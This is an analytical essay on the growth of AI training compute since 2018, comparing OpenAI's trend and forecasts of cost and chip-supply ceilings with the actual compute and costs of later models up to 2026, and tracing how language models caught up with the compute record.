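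Falling compute prices would only slightly delay the point at which the cost of training on the trend line reaches US GDP. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, that point would move from June to November 2026. If the doubling took two years, it would move to May 2027. The delays are short because compute on the trend line doubles about 3.5 times a year. Lohn and Musser were also sceptical about falling prices. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more standard 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Manufacturers had made training two to three times faster mainly by using less precise arithmetic, and precision can be reduced only so far before the model performs worse.

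Large errors in the spending benchmarks also barely change the date when the trend reaches them. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion in the economy of their time, and projected that the trend would reach that amount in October 2024. NASA's peak budget, which Carey used, was about 0.55% of GDP. The two figures differ by a factor of four, but spending on the trend line grows that much in seven months.

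The projection's starting point is a less visible choice, but it moves the dates further. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017. Doubling that every 3.4 months gives more than 50 million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, about fifty times Lohn and Musser's figure. They probably extended a fitted line, and AlphaGo Zero lies well above it. Starting from AlphaGo Zero instead would bring all their dates forward by about 19 months. Their projections are therefore cautious, as are the low prices they chose to avoid overstating the coming slowdown.

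They also asked whether enough chips would exist, regardless of budget. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia made about 15% of them, a rate of about 75 million a year, and earned 37% of its revenue from data centres. They assumed that 37% of its chips also went to data centres and that Nvidia had 80% of that market, which implies that about 35 million suitable chips reached data centres each year. Because chips last about three years, the total stock would be about 105 million. At the speed that experiments had achieved on an A100, this stock could do about 1.9 × 10^10 petaflop/s-days of computation in three years of uninterrupted work. The trend line reaches that amount in December 2025, when training a single model would need every such chip in the world's data centres for three years.

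The count of 35 million is almost certainly too high, as Lohn and Musser partly acknowledge, because data-centre chips cost much more than gaming chips and so make up a smaller share of units than of revenue. They point out that even a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year. Later data support their conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a much faster chip than the A100, by the end of 2025. At a third of their peak speed, all those chips together would have needed more than seven years to complete the training run projected by the trend.

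The last obstacle in the CSET report is coordination between chips, since the largest models no longer fit on one. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model from 2021, was spread over 280 GPUs, with its layers divided among 35 servers and each layer split across eight GPUs. At that scale, chips spend a good deal of time waiting for one another's results. Lohn and Musser considered this communication arguably the main impediment to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could divide transformers much further. They did not estimate when it would limit growth, so it is harder to assess than the cost and supply projections. The growth in chip numbers since then suggests that engineers found the problem tractable.

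### What training runs have cost

Developers spent much less than these projections, though the comparison is complicated because people measure the cost of a model in different ways. The purchase price of the hardware is the largest figure. The amortised cost includes only the share of the hardware's useful life that a training run uses, plus electricity. Rental prices usually fall in between, since they include the owner's profit.

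| Final training run | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | $0.6 million | Amortised hardware and energy |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $1.65 million to $4.6 million | Rental |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | $30 million | Amortised hardware and energy |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million | Amortised hardware and energy |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | Rental; amortised hardware and energy gives the same |

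Lohn and Musser calculated the lower figure for GPT-3 by assuming that the chips always run at peak speed. They thought the cloud company Lambda Labs' estimate of $4.6 million was probably closer to the true cost. A model that matched their trend line on the day GPT-3 was released would have cost $9.4 million.

Cottier and colleagues supplied the figures for AlphaGo Zero, Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. They studied 45 models that had each been among the ten most compute-intensive at release, and found that the amortised cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Using rental prices instead roughly doubled the individual estimates but left the growth rate almost the same, at 2.6-fold a year. The individual estimates may be off by a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and by a factor of five for models trained on Google's chips, which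 Google did not sell. Errors of that size are too small to change the result of the comparison with Carey's projection. If the cost of record runs had risen from $600,000 in October 2017 at the corrected rate of six- to ninefold a year, GPT-4's run would have cost between $10 billion and $80 billion.

Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is roughly consistent with this. Epoch AI inferred from vague statements by the developer, xAI, that the training used 246 million hours of H100 time at about $2 an hour, or roughly $500 million in total. By this estimate, Grok 4 cost about as much as the hypothetical model on Lohn and Musser's line for the end of 2021, but arrived three and a half years later.

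More recent measurements suggest somewhat faster growth, though they do not all agree. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the most expensive run to date, and finds only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so a more expensive run could easily be missing.

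The price of computation has fallen much as Carey assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold since 2023 have offered 49% more performance per dollar each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the price falls tenfold in 5.8 years. The ends of the interval give 4.5 and 7.5 years, which are also inside Carey's range of 4 to 12. The rate is nearly the same over a longer period: Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a tenfold improvement every 5.7 years. Performance per dollar improved almost not at all between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over. Carey's ten-year figure required a thousandfold gain from specialised chips, which has not happened.

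Multiplying the two late-2026 rates, 3.5 for spending and 1.49 for compute per dollar, gives about 5.2-fold growth in compute a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for leading language models since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper chips. For OpenAI's original period, Carey's price range implies that spending contributed between three quarters and nine tenths of the growth.

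### One run and the whole bill

Each of these sums is only part of what a developer spends on a model, and a smaller part of what it spends on computing overall. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost of the training run. They estimated that staff costs, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the full cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models. Electricity made up only 2% to 6%.

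Developers also spend far more on experiments and other development work than on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about 10% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23% and 12% of their R&D compute budgets on final runs. OpenAI paid another $1.8 billion that year to run its models for users, according to Epoch AI.

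Carey's ceiling is based on a limit of $20 billion for one run, which would require a company as large as Google to spend its entire research budget on a single experiment. If the company spends only a tenth of that budget on the final run, as OpenAI did, the limit falls to $2 billion and spending reaches it 1.05 to 1.28 years sooner.

Companies' total spending on compute has meanwhile reached a level that Carey treated as the most a company could spend. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of this spending pays for serving customers, so it doesn't show that any single training run has cost close to $20 billion. The largest published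 estimate for a single run, for Grok 4, is a fortieth of that.

Carey's company limit also assumed that a developer pays out of its own budget. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic avoided doing so. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and chips. Investors then agreed to lend nearly all of it. About $34.5 billion of the debt goes to a separate company that buys Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion and asked 8.5% on the portion without a guarantee, which is also repaid last.

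Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. One company's loans are weak evidence for a general claim, and lenders who count on rising revenue could withdraw quickly if it stopped rising. But the loans show that a developer can spend more than its current income.

### What a ceiling proves

Analyses by Carey and by Lohn and Musser established that compute could not keep growing more than tenfold a year for much longer. That conclusion is very secure, because at such a rate even large errors in the budget hardly change the date by which the growth must end. But this is only the latest possible date. Carey called the figures upper bounds and noted that the trend might stop sooner, suddenly or gradually, if AI research proved less useful than investors hoped.

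Growth can also slow for reasons that have little to do with the largest affordable budget. Epoch AI tentatively suggests one for the years around 2018. Until then, experiments had been small compared with the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 100 petaflop/s-days, they needed large, purpose-built clusters, which take longer to assemble. If this is right, the easy scaling ended when record runs still cost a few million dollars, thousands of times less than Carey's company limit.

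A ceiling is much harder to date if growth is slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when a training run would cost 1% of US GDP, the threshold that Carey expected the trend to reach by about 2024. A simple extrapolation, with costs growing about threefold a year, gave 2032. The paper's preferred forecast assumed that growth would slow to about 1.6-fold a year from 2025, and gave 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. It also assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $380 million, which is close to the estimated cost of Grok 4, but its assumed growth rate looks too low so far.

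Lohn and Musser's calculation puts a ceiling on the rate of growth, but it can't show what would happen afterwards. They still inferred that progress would depend less on more compute and more on better algorithms, better hardware and systems designed for particular uses. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. They also suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI was adapting GPT-3 into products such as the programming tool Codex instead of building something larger. A later CSET paper took much the same view, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes demand for the largest models as apparently slowing.

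Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. They underestimated how much it could still grow at a rate well below elevenfold a year. At fivefold a year, compute rises more than 3,000-fold in five years, while the cost of a run, growing 3.5-fold a year, rises about 500-fold. Starting from GPT-3's few million dollars, that brings the cost to a billion or two, which large companies can afford. The 2018 trend was unaffordable, but that was no reason to expect developers to turn away from scale, and the spending of 2025 and 2026 shows that they did not.

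In May 2026, Epoch AI published a newer ceiling argument that avoids this mistake. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, which is about 3% of US GDP and as much as OpenAI's 2018 figure for the world's entire hardware budget. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been quadrupling each year while the world's total triples. If that continues, they will use about 80% of the total within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the industry builds. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would then need investment to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. It does not conclude that progress would otherwise stop, since even with flat investment the stock of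 chips would keep growing for years, each new generation would be better than the last, and developers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

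## Whether the growth continued after 2018

In June 2018, a month after OpenAI published its trend, its co-founder Greg Brockman told the US Congress that the growth would last another five years. His prediction makes the third premise, that the growth continues, unusually easy to test. He made it in two forms, one much stronger than the other.

### Brockman's forecast

Brockman made the claim more cautiously in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, where he wrote that current methods allowed for "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". This would be hard to get wrong, because "substantial" could mean almost anything and "allowed for" only concerns what developers could do. In the paragraph before, he wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but gave no end date. As support, he mentioned more than 45 hardware start-ups that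 OpenAI was following, most of them working with proven technology.

Brockman made a stronger claim when he spoke at the hearing. In the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he says that OpenAI expected the doubling every three and a half months to "continue for the next five years using only today's proven hardware technologies". Carey quoted this version and called it bold.

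He also told the committee that the growth since 2012 was as if a phone battery that lasts a day had come to last 800 years, and that in another five years it would last 100 million years. Eight hundred years is 292,000 days, which matches OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase. Going from 800 years to 100 million is a further 125,000-fold increase, close to the 145,000-fold that five years of doubling every 3.5 months would give. Because its figures match the trend, the comparison can serve as the forecast.

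The five years covered by Brockman's forecast ended in June 2023. The largest known training run by then was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 230,000 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, the record when Brockman testified, had used 1,860. The record had grown about 124-fold, a thousandth of the growth he had told Congress to expect. Growth was larger if measured from the fitted trend line, which was well below AlphaGo Zero in mid-2018, but it still fell short of the forecast by a factor of more than 100.

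The written version holds up better only because it is loosely worded. If "substantial increases each year" meant a new record each year, it was wrong from the start, because no documented training run clearly used more compute than AlphaGo Zero until GPT-3, nearly two years after the hearing.

### Less than one doubling in three years

In April 2021, Alex Lyzhov posted a short note titled *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. Lyzhov added estimates for several newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before 2018. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

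GPT-3 set the new record for training compute. By OpenAI's figures, it used 1.96 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which is 0.97 doublings in 31 months. OpenAI's trend would have produced nine doublings in that time. Sevilla and colleagues give Lyzhov's own ratio as 1.5, which implies a somewhat higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero. None of the other candidates on Lyzhov's list used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Meena, a Google chatbot, used slightly less, and DeepMind's AlphaFold used less than a thousandth as much.

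The comments mostly debated AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, because an earlier calculation had put its training compute high enough to continue the trend. That calculation assumed 600 agents, each training on 16 of Google's TPU chips for 14 days, for a total of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about fifteen times the figure for AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov thought this misread DeepMind's announcement, because the 14 days covered the whole league of agents, and new agents branched off from older ones that then stopped learning. Lyzhov instead used the later scientific paper, in which 12 agents trained for 44 days, and got 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the same as AlphaGo Zero. Another commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips each, and put the correct figure at 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

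Careful estimates of AlphaStar's training compute differed by a factor of 40, even though DeepMind had described the system in some detail. The earliest estimate would put it at about eight times GPT-3's and overturn Lyzhov's finding. The finding stands under the corrected figure, which is well under half of AlphaGo Zero's.

Commenters also suggested possible reasons for the stall. One passed on a suggestion that disruptions to supply and demand had caused it, in which case it could be temporary. Another thought a bigger model needed a purpose, either revenue or an experiment in which size mattered, and asked whether anyone had yet earned back the $5 million to $12 million that GPT-3 may have cost.

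### Two places to start the line

Lyzhov said the trend was over. Some months later, Lohn and Musser, writing for CSET, treated it as one that would have to break within a few years, if it had not broken already. They could disagree this much because a forecast depends on its starting point as well as its growth rate, and OpenAI's chart has two possible starting points.

Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's fitted line at a doubling every 3.4 months. On that line, training compute reaches about 20,000 petaflop/s-days in late May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, so the line was too high by a factor of 5.5.

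The alternative is to start from the record itself. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and GPT-3 came 31 months later:

1,860 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 1,000,000 petaflop/s-days

That is about 280 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Both calculations use the same growth rate, so their results always differ by the same factor of about fifty. That factor is how far AlphaGo Zero was above the fitted line when DeepMind published it.

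A factor of 5.5 is small on this scale. OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two to three for each estimate, and 5.5-fold growth takes about eight months at the trend's pace. Someone looking at the fitted line in 2020 could reasonably think that the largest models were slightly behind the trend, but comparing one record with the next would show only one doubling where the trend predicted nine.

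Lyzhov used both starting points. The claim of less than one doubling compares record training runs. Lyzhov also estimated that staying on the trend line in April 2021 would take a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The figure of 100 must come from the line on the chart, because Lohn and Musser's version of the line gives about 50 times GPT-3 for the same month, while extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero would have given more than 2,500 times.

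The fairer starting point depends on what is being tested. OpenAI's claim was about the largest training runs, and both its headline figure of a 300,000-fold increase and Brockman's battery comparison ended at AlphaGo Zero, so anyone who took them at face value was extrapolating from that record run. The fitted line is better for forecasting, because starting from an exceptional point assumes that whatever made it exceptional will last.

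By the start of 2022, the trend had broken by either measure. The fitted line was at just over a million petaflop/s-days, while the largest training run in Sevilla and colleagues' data had used about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 12,000 petaflop/s-days. The shortfall had grown from 5.5-fold to almost ninetyfold in nineteen months.

### One trend that slowed, or two trends

OpenAI's fifteen systems and Lyzhov's handful of additions can't show whether a steady trend had slowed down or had never been as steady as it looked. Sevilla and colleagues analyzed 93 systems from AlexNet to February 2022. For the years OpenAI covered, they found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. For the whole period, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 6.8, which is 4.3-fold growth a year instead of OpenAI's 11.5-fold.

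They offer two explanations for the difference. The simpler is that there was a single trend that slowed, with training compute doubling every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards. The other is that a separate class of projects using unusually large amounts of compute emerged in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. If these are counted separately, compute for ordinary systems grew at nearly the same rate throughout, doubling every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it. Compute for the large projects doubled every 3.0 months at first and then every 8.7 months. On this account, OpenAI's trend line was so steep because it began with ordinary systems and ended with large ones.

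Sevilla and colleagues prefer the explanation that treats the large projects as a separate class. It fits what happened after 2017 better, and they think a sharp departure in funding accounts for these projects. Their numbers also support it in another way. The doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than the doubling time of either part. This couldn't happen if a single line merely bent, because its average slope would lie between the slopes of its two parts. There must also be a drop where the parts meet. The line through the earlier systems reaches about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, while the line through the later ones starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. One would expect this drop if a few very expensive projects had pulled up the end of the earlier line, though a change in which papers the dataset included could have the same effect.

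Sevilla and colleagues write that they are not confident in the distinction between the classes. They first picked the large systems by eye and then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce their choice. When they tried other thresholds, the doubling time of the large systems from 2016 to 2022 stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months.

These two explanations differ mainly in what they say about ordinary systems. Under both, growth among the largest models was slower after 2017, so the choice between them doesn't matter much for predicting how large the biggest models will get.

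Breaking the data down by field gives another reason to distrust the steep end of OpenAI's chart. Compute for image systems grew fairly regularly, doubling every 6.0 months from 2009 to 2022. Game-playing systems, which supplied OpenAI's highest point, show no usable trend. The central estimate from 13 of them is a doubling every 4.5 months, but the interval is so wide that it includes the possibility that compute shrank. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that different games may amount to different fields, or that researchers never pushed steadily for scale in games.

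### The two Go programs

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master, an early 2017 version of AlphaGo that OpenAI's chart leaves out, had already used about twenty times as much compute as any earlier system. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero strongly affect the measured trend. They made growth look faster when they were the newest points, but once later systems were added to the data, they made growth since 2017 look slower because it was measured from such a high starting point.

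Sevilla and colleagues tested this by looking only at systems that set a new record for training compute. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months for 2016 to 2022, though they write a year in the text. The 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, so wide that the estimate is nearly uninformative. Without these two Go programs, the doubling time is 7.5 months and the points lie much closer to the trend line. Removing them also raises the number of records from seven to nine, because several later models would have set records if not for those two.

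The doubling time for record-setting systems from 2009 to 2016 was 7.2 months. By this estimate, apart from two extraordinary Go programs, record training runs had grown about threefold a year since 2009 and continued at that pace, with little change in 2018. But the 2009 to 2016 estimate relies on seven systems, and its interval runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months, which includes a doubling time of 3.4 months.

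If there was a real slowdown, it needs a cause. Sevilla and colleagues list four candidates:

- the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price
- the difficulty of building clusters and software for models too big for one machine
- limits on budgets
- large models that companies did not disclose

The chip shortage came too late to explain why no known model exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute in 2018 or 2019. Undisclosed models could explain it, but OpenAI suspected that such models existed before 2018 too, so this explanation works only if secrecy increased.

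The engineering explanation looks better, since a large language model is much harder to spread over many chips than AlphaGo Zero's practice games. Mistakes were also expensive to fix. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training text, but judged that retraining the model would cost too much.

### Growth at the frontier since 2018

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models, up from 98 two years earlier, so it could study the largest models as a group instead of relying on single records. It defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. One unusually large model can raise the record a lot but changes the top ten much less, so this measure deserves more weight than the record.

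The data show a slowdown. Compute at the frontier grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period from 2010, but a trend line with a bend around 2018 fits far better than a straight one. The bend could fall anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. After it, growth was 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). These figures exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them keeps the best estimate for the bend at the start of 2018 but lowers growth since then to 3.3-fold a year. Lohn, one of the two CSET authors, returned to the question in 2023 using Epoch AI's data and also found slower growth at the frontier after about 2017.

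Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, and acknowledges that the result is sensitive to choices such as how to treat the Go programs. It is even more tentative about why growth slowed, suggesting that developers had used up the spare hardware it calls a "compute overhang" and now needed dedicated clusters. This is much the same as the engineering explanation from 2022 and fits the order of events, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

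Epoch AI also checked its rates against later models. It started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and asked how large the biggest model should have been when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and when Google released Gemini Ultra that December:

| Growth per year from GPT-3 | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Fivefold | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
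| 11.5-fold (OpenAI's trend) | 29 × 10^25 | 170 × 10^25 |
| Estimate for the actual model | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Even if the projection starts from GPT-3, leaving out the two slow years before it, the growth rate OpenAI reported in 2018 overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 14 after less than three years. For Gemini Ultra, released nine months after GPT-4, the overestimate is more than 30-fold.

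Epoch AI derived the four- and fivefold rates from data that include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so using them to predict those models' compute is not a fair test. It therefore repeated the extrapolation using growth rates from models that predate GPT-3. Between 2010 and June 2020, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. The range is wide, but GPT-4's compute falls well within it.

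A forecaster in mid-2020 with a good dataset could therefore have done much better than OpenAI's trend. It's less clear that a forecaster in May 2018 could have. Sevilla and colleagues had twice as many systems as OpenAI for the years up to 2017 and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so adding systems from the same five years would not have helped. The improvement came from covering a longer period, which included two slower years at the start and two more at the end that OpenAI could not have seen.

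### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

The slower growth has continued. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, which have long been the largest models of any kind, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, about two thirds as often as in the trend OpenAI measured.

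The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10^26. The largest published estimate is now for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in September 2026. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'Ai?* (2026) puts the run at nearly 10^27 FLOP, from a New York Times graphic that uses Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI described the run as its largest, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

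Both of OpenAI's starting points imply a date by which a run of each size should have happened. The shortfall is the number of times larger the projected run was on the day the actual model came out:

| Model | Released | Petaflop/s-days | Due on the fitted line (shortfall) | Due counting from AlphaGo Zero (shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | September 2019 (5.5) | January 2018 (280) |
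| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 230,000 | May 2021 (80) | October 2019 (over 4,000) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.8 million | September 2022 (1,000) | early 2021 (50,000) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 12 million | December 2022 (8,000) | May 2021 (400,000) |

GPT-6 Astra was nearly four years late by the fitted line and more than five years late counting from AlphaGo Zero. The shortfalls in compute measure the same gap. If compute is expected to grow more than tenfold a year, a model that arrives four years late has thousands of times less than the trend predicted for that date.

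Extrapolating the 2018 trend to 2026 overestimated compute by a factor of thousands at best, but the prediction that runs of 10^27 FLOP were on the way was right, if a few years too early. If actual compute grows fivefold a year, the delay grows by about four months each year, because a year of actual growth equals about eight months of growth on the 2018 trend.

Brockman's forecast of 125,000-fold growth from AlphaGo Zero implies a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would be due in June 2023 by the same method. GPT-6 Astra is still short of that by a factor of twenty. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run of that size will come in mid-2028, five years late.

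Info Data also reports that GPT-6 Astra took more than 50 million times as much computation as the first GPT of 2018. Over eight years that is a doubling every 3.9 months, and it would be easy to conclude that OpenAI's trend had held after all. It hadn't, because the first GPT was nowhere near a record run. By OpenAI's own estimates AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,900 times as much compute eight months earlier, so most of a decade's growth in the GPT series began with catching up. (The multiple may be too high as well. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the underlying figure for the first GPT as 18 quintillion operations, about a fifth of what OpenAI estimated.)

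### Signs of a further slowdown

The known records for training compute have recently fallen behind even the fivefold annual trend. The record roughly doubled in the fourteen months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, while fivefold annual growth would have raised it more than sixfold. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, it has grown about 3.6-fold a year.

Two data points with a large margin of error are weak evidence of a new slowdown. Developers now publish very little about their training runs, so a larger one could easily be missing from the data. The size of the largest known run is also a more erratic measure than the trend across several leading models, as the Go programs showed.

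In at least one case, a leading developer deliberately trained a flagship model on less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 came after months of headlines claiming that scaling was dead, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* connects the reduction to post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up post-training productively, and competition left it little time to try.

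Although GPT-5's training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thought that GPT-5 had probably required more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute had risen from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year. It predicted that the next flagship model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest training run so far, confirmed the prediction.

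One source of growth, longer training runs, seems likely to run out. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts a shorter run later can overtake one who started earlier. On current trends the longest runs will reach nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the contribution from longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

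Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and OpenAI appears to be planning for that. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Brockman, now OpenAI's president, calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and reports plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. A run on four times as many chips, at the same speed and for the same time, would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. To stay on the fivefold trend from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have to finish that run by about July 2027.

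## Whether the growth would reach language models

OpenAI's trend described the largest training runs in any field, and from October 2017 to May 2020 the record belonged to a Go program. A projection about language models therefore needs the further premise that the growth reaches them. What this involves is easier to see if the compute of the largest language model is written as a product:

language compute = record in any field × language's share of the record

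OpenAI's doubling time applies only to the record for training compute, so compute for language models would grow at the same rate only if the largest model's compute stayed a constant share of that record. If compute for game-playing systems kept growing faster, the share would fall, and compute for language models could stay flat while the trend continued. If developers moved their spending towards language, the share would rise, and compute for language models could grow enormously without any new record, until the share reached 1 and a language model held the record. Between 2018 and 2020, nearly all the growth in compute for language models came from a rise in this share.

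### Language on OpenAI's charts

Only two of the fifteen systems on OpenAI's 2018 chart handle text, and both are translation systems. Seq2Seq, from 2014, uses one network to read a sentence and another to write the translation, and took about 0.09 petaflop/s-days to train. OpenAI estimated that Google's 2016 translation system took 79. These figures imply a doubling time of about two and a half months, faster than the overall trend, and AlphaGo Zero used about 24 times as much compute as Google's system. But the estimate for Google's system includes a guessed factor of 32. Without it, the doubling time is about five months and AlphaGo Zero used nearly 800 times as much compute. Two points can't establish a trend, and neither system is a language model of the kind that chatbots run on, since both learned from pairs of translated sentences.

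The original transformer, which mattered most for later language models, appears only in OpenAI's separate list of six results that had needed modest compute. Two other entries on that list also concern language. A 2014 translation method used 0.018 petaflop/s-days, and word2vec, a technique for representing words as lists of numbers, used less than 0.00045. OpenAI included the list to show that important results did not require massive compute, and a reader in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that language research was doing well without large amounts of it.

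The November 2019 addendum included an extra graph that split the data into fundamentals, speech, language, vision and games. This was the right way to find out whether the growth had reached language, but the addendum's data stopped in December 2017. By the time the addendum appeared, Google had published T5, which used about 4,000 times as much compute as the original transformer.

In larger datasets, training compute grew somewhat faster for language than for other fields over the long run. Sevilla and colleagues found that from 2009 to 2022 it doubled every 4.8 months for language (95% interval 4.1 to 6.2, based on 36 systems) and every 6.0 months for vision (5.1 to 7.4). The intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. Language models had not always lagged in compute, either. Epoch AI's table of training hardware includes a 2007 language model, built by counting word sequences,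 that used 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 processors, three times the compute of AlexNet, which came five years later.

### The gap between language and Go

The original transformer appeared in June 2017 and AlphaGo Zero four months later. On OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 21,000 times as much compute, a gap of 14.4 doublings, or four years of growth at the trend's pace. Language models closed it in less than three years:

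| Model | Published | Petaflop/s-days | AlphaGo Zero's compute relative to the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (Google) | June 2017 | 0.089 | 21,000 times |
| First GPT (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 0.96 | 1,900 times |
| BERT-Large (Google) | October 2018 | 6.2 | 300 times |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | tens | roughly 20 to 90 times |
| T5, largest version (Google) | October 2019 | 382 | 5 times |
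| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 1,300 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3,640 | half |

The figure for the first GPT is OpenAI's chip-time estimate. The figures for BERT-Large, GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3 are from Brown and colleagues. The Meena figure is from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which uses Google's measurements. That paper's figure for T5 is about a fifth higher than Brown and colleagues', but the difference hardly matters across a 40,000-fold range.

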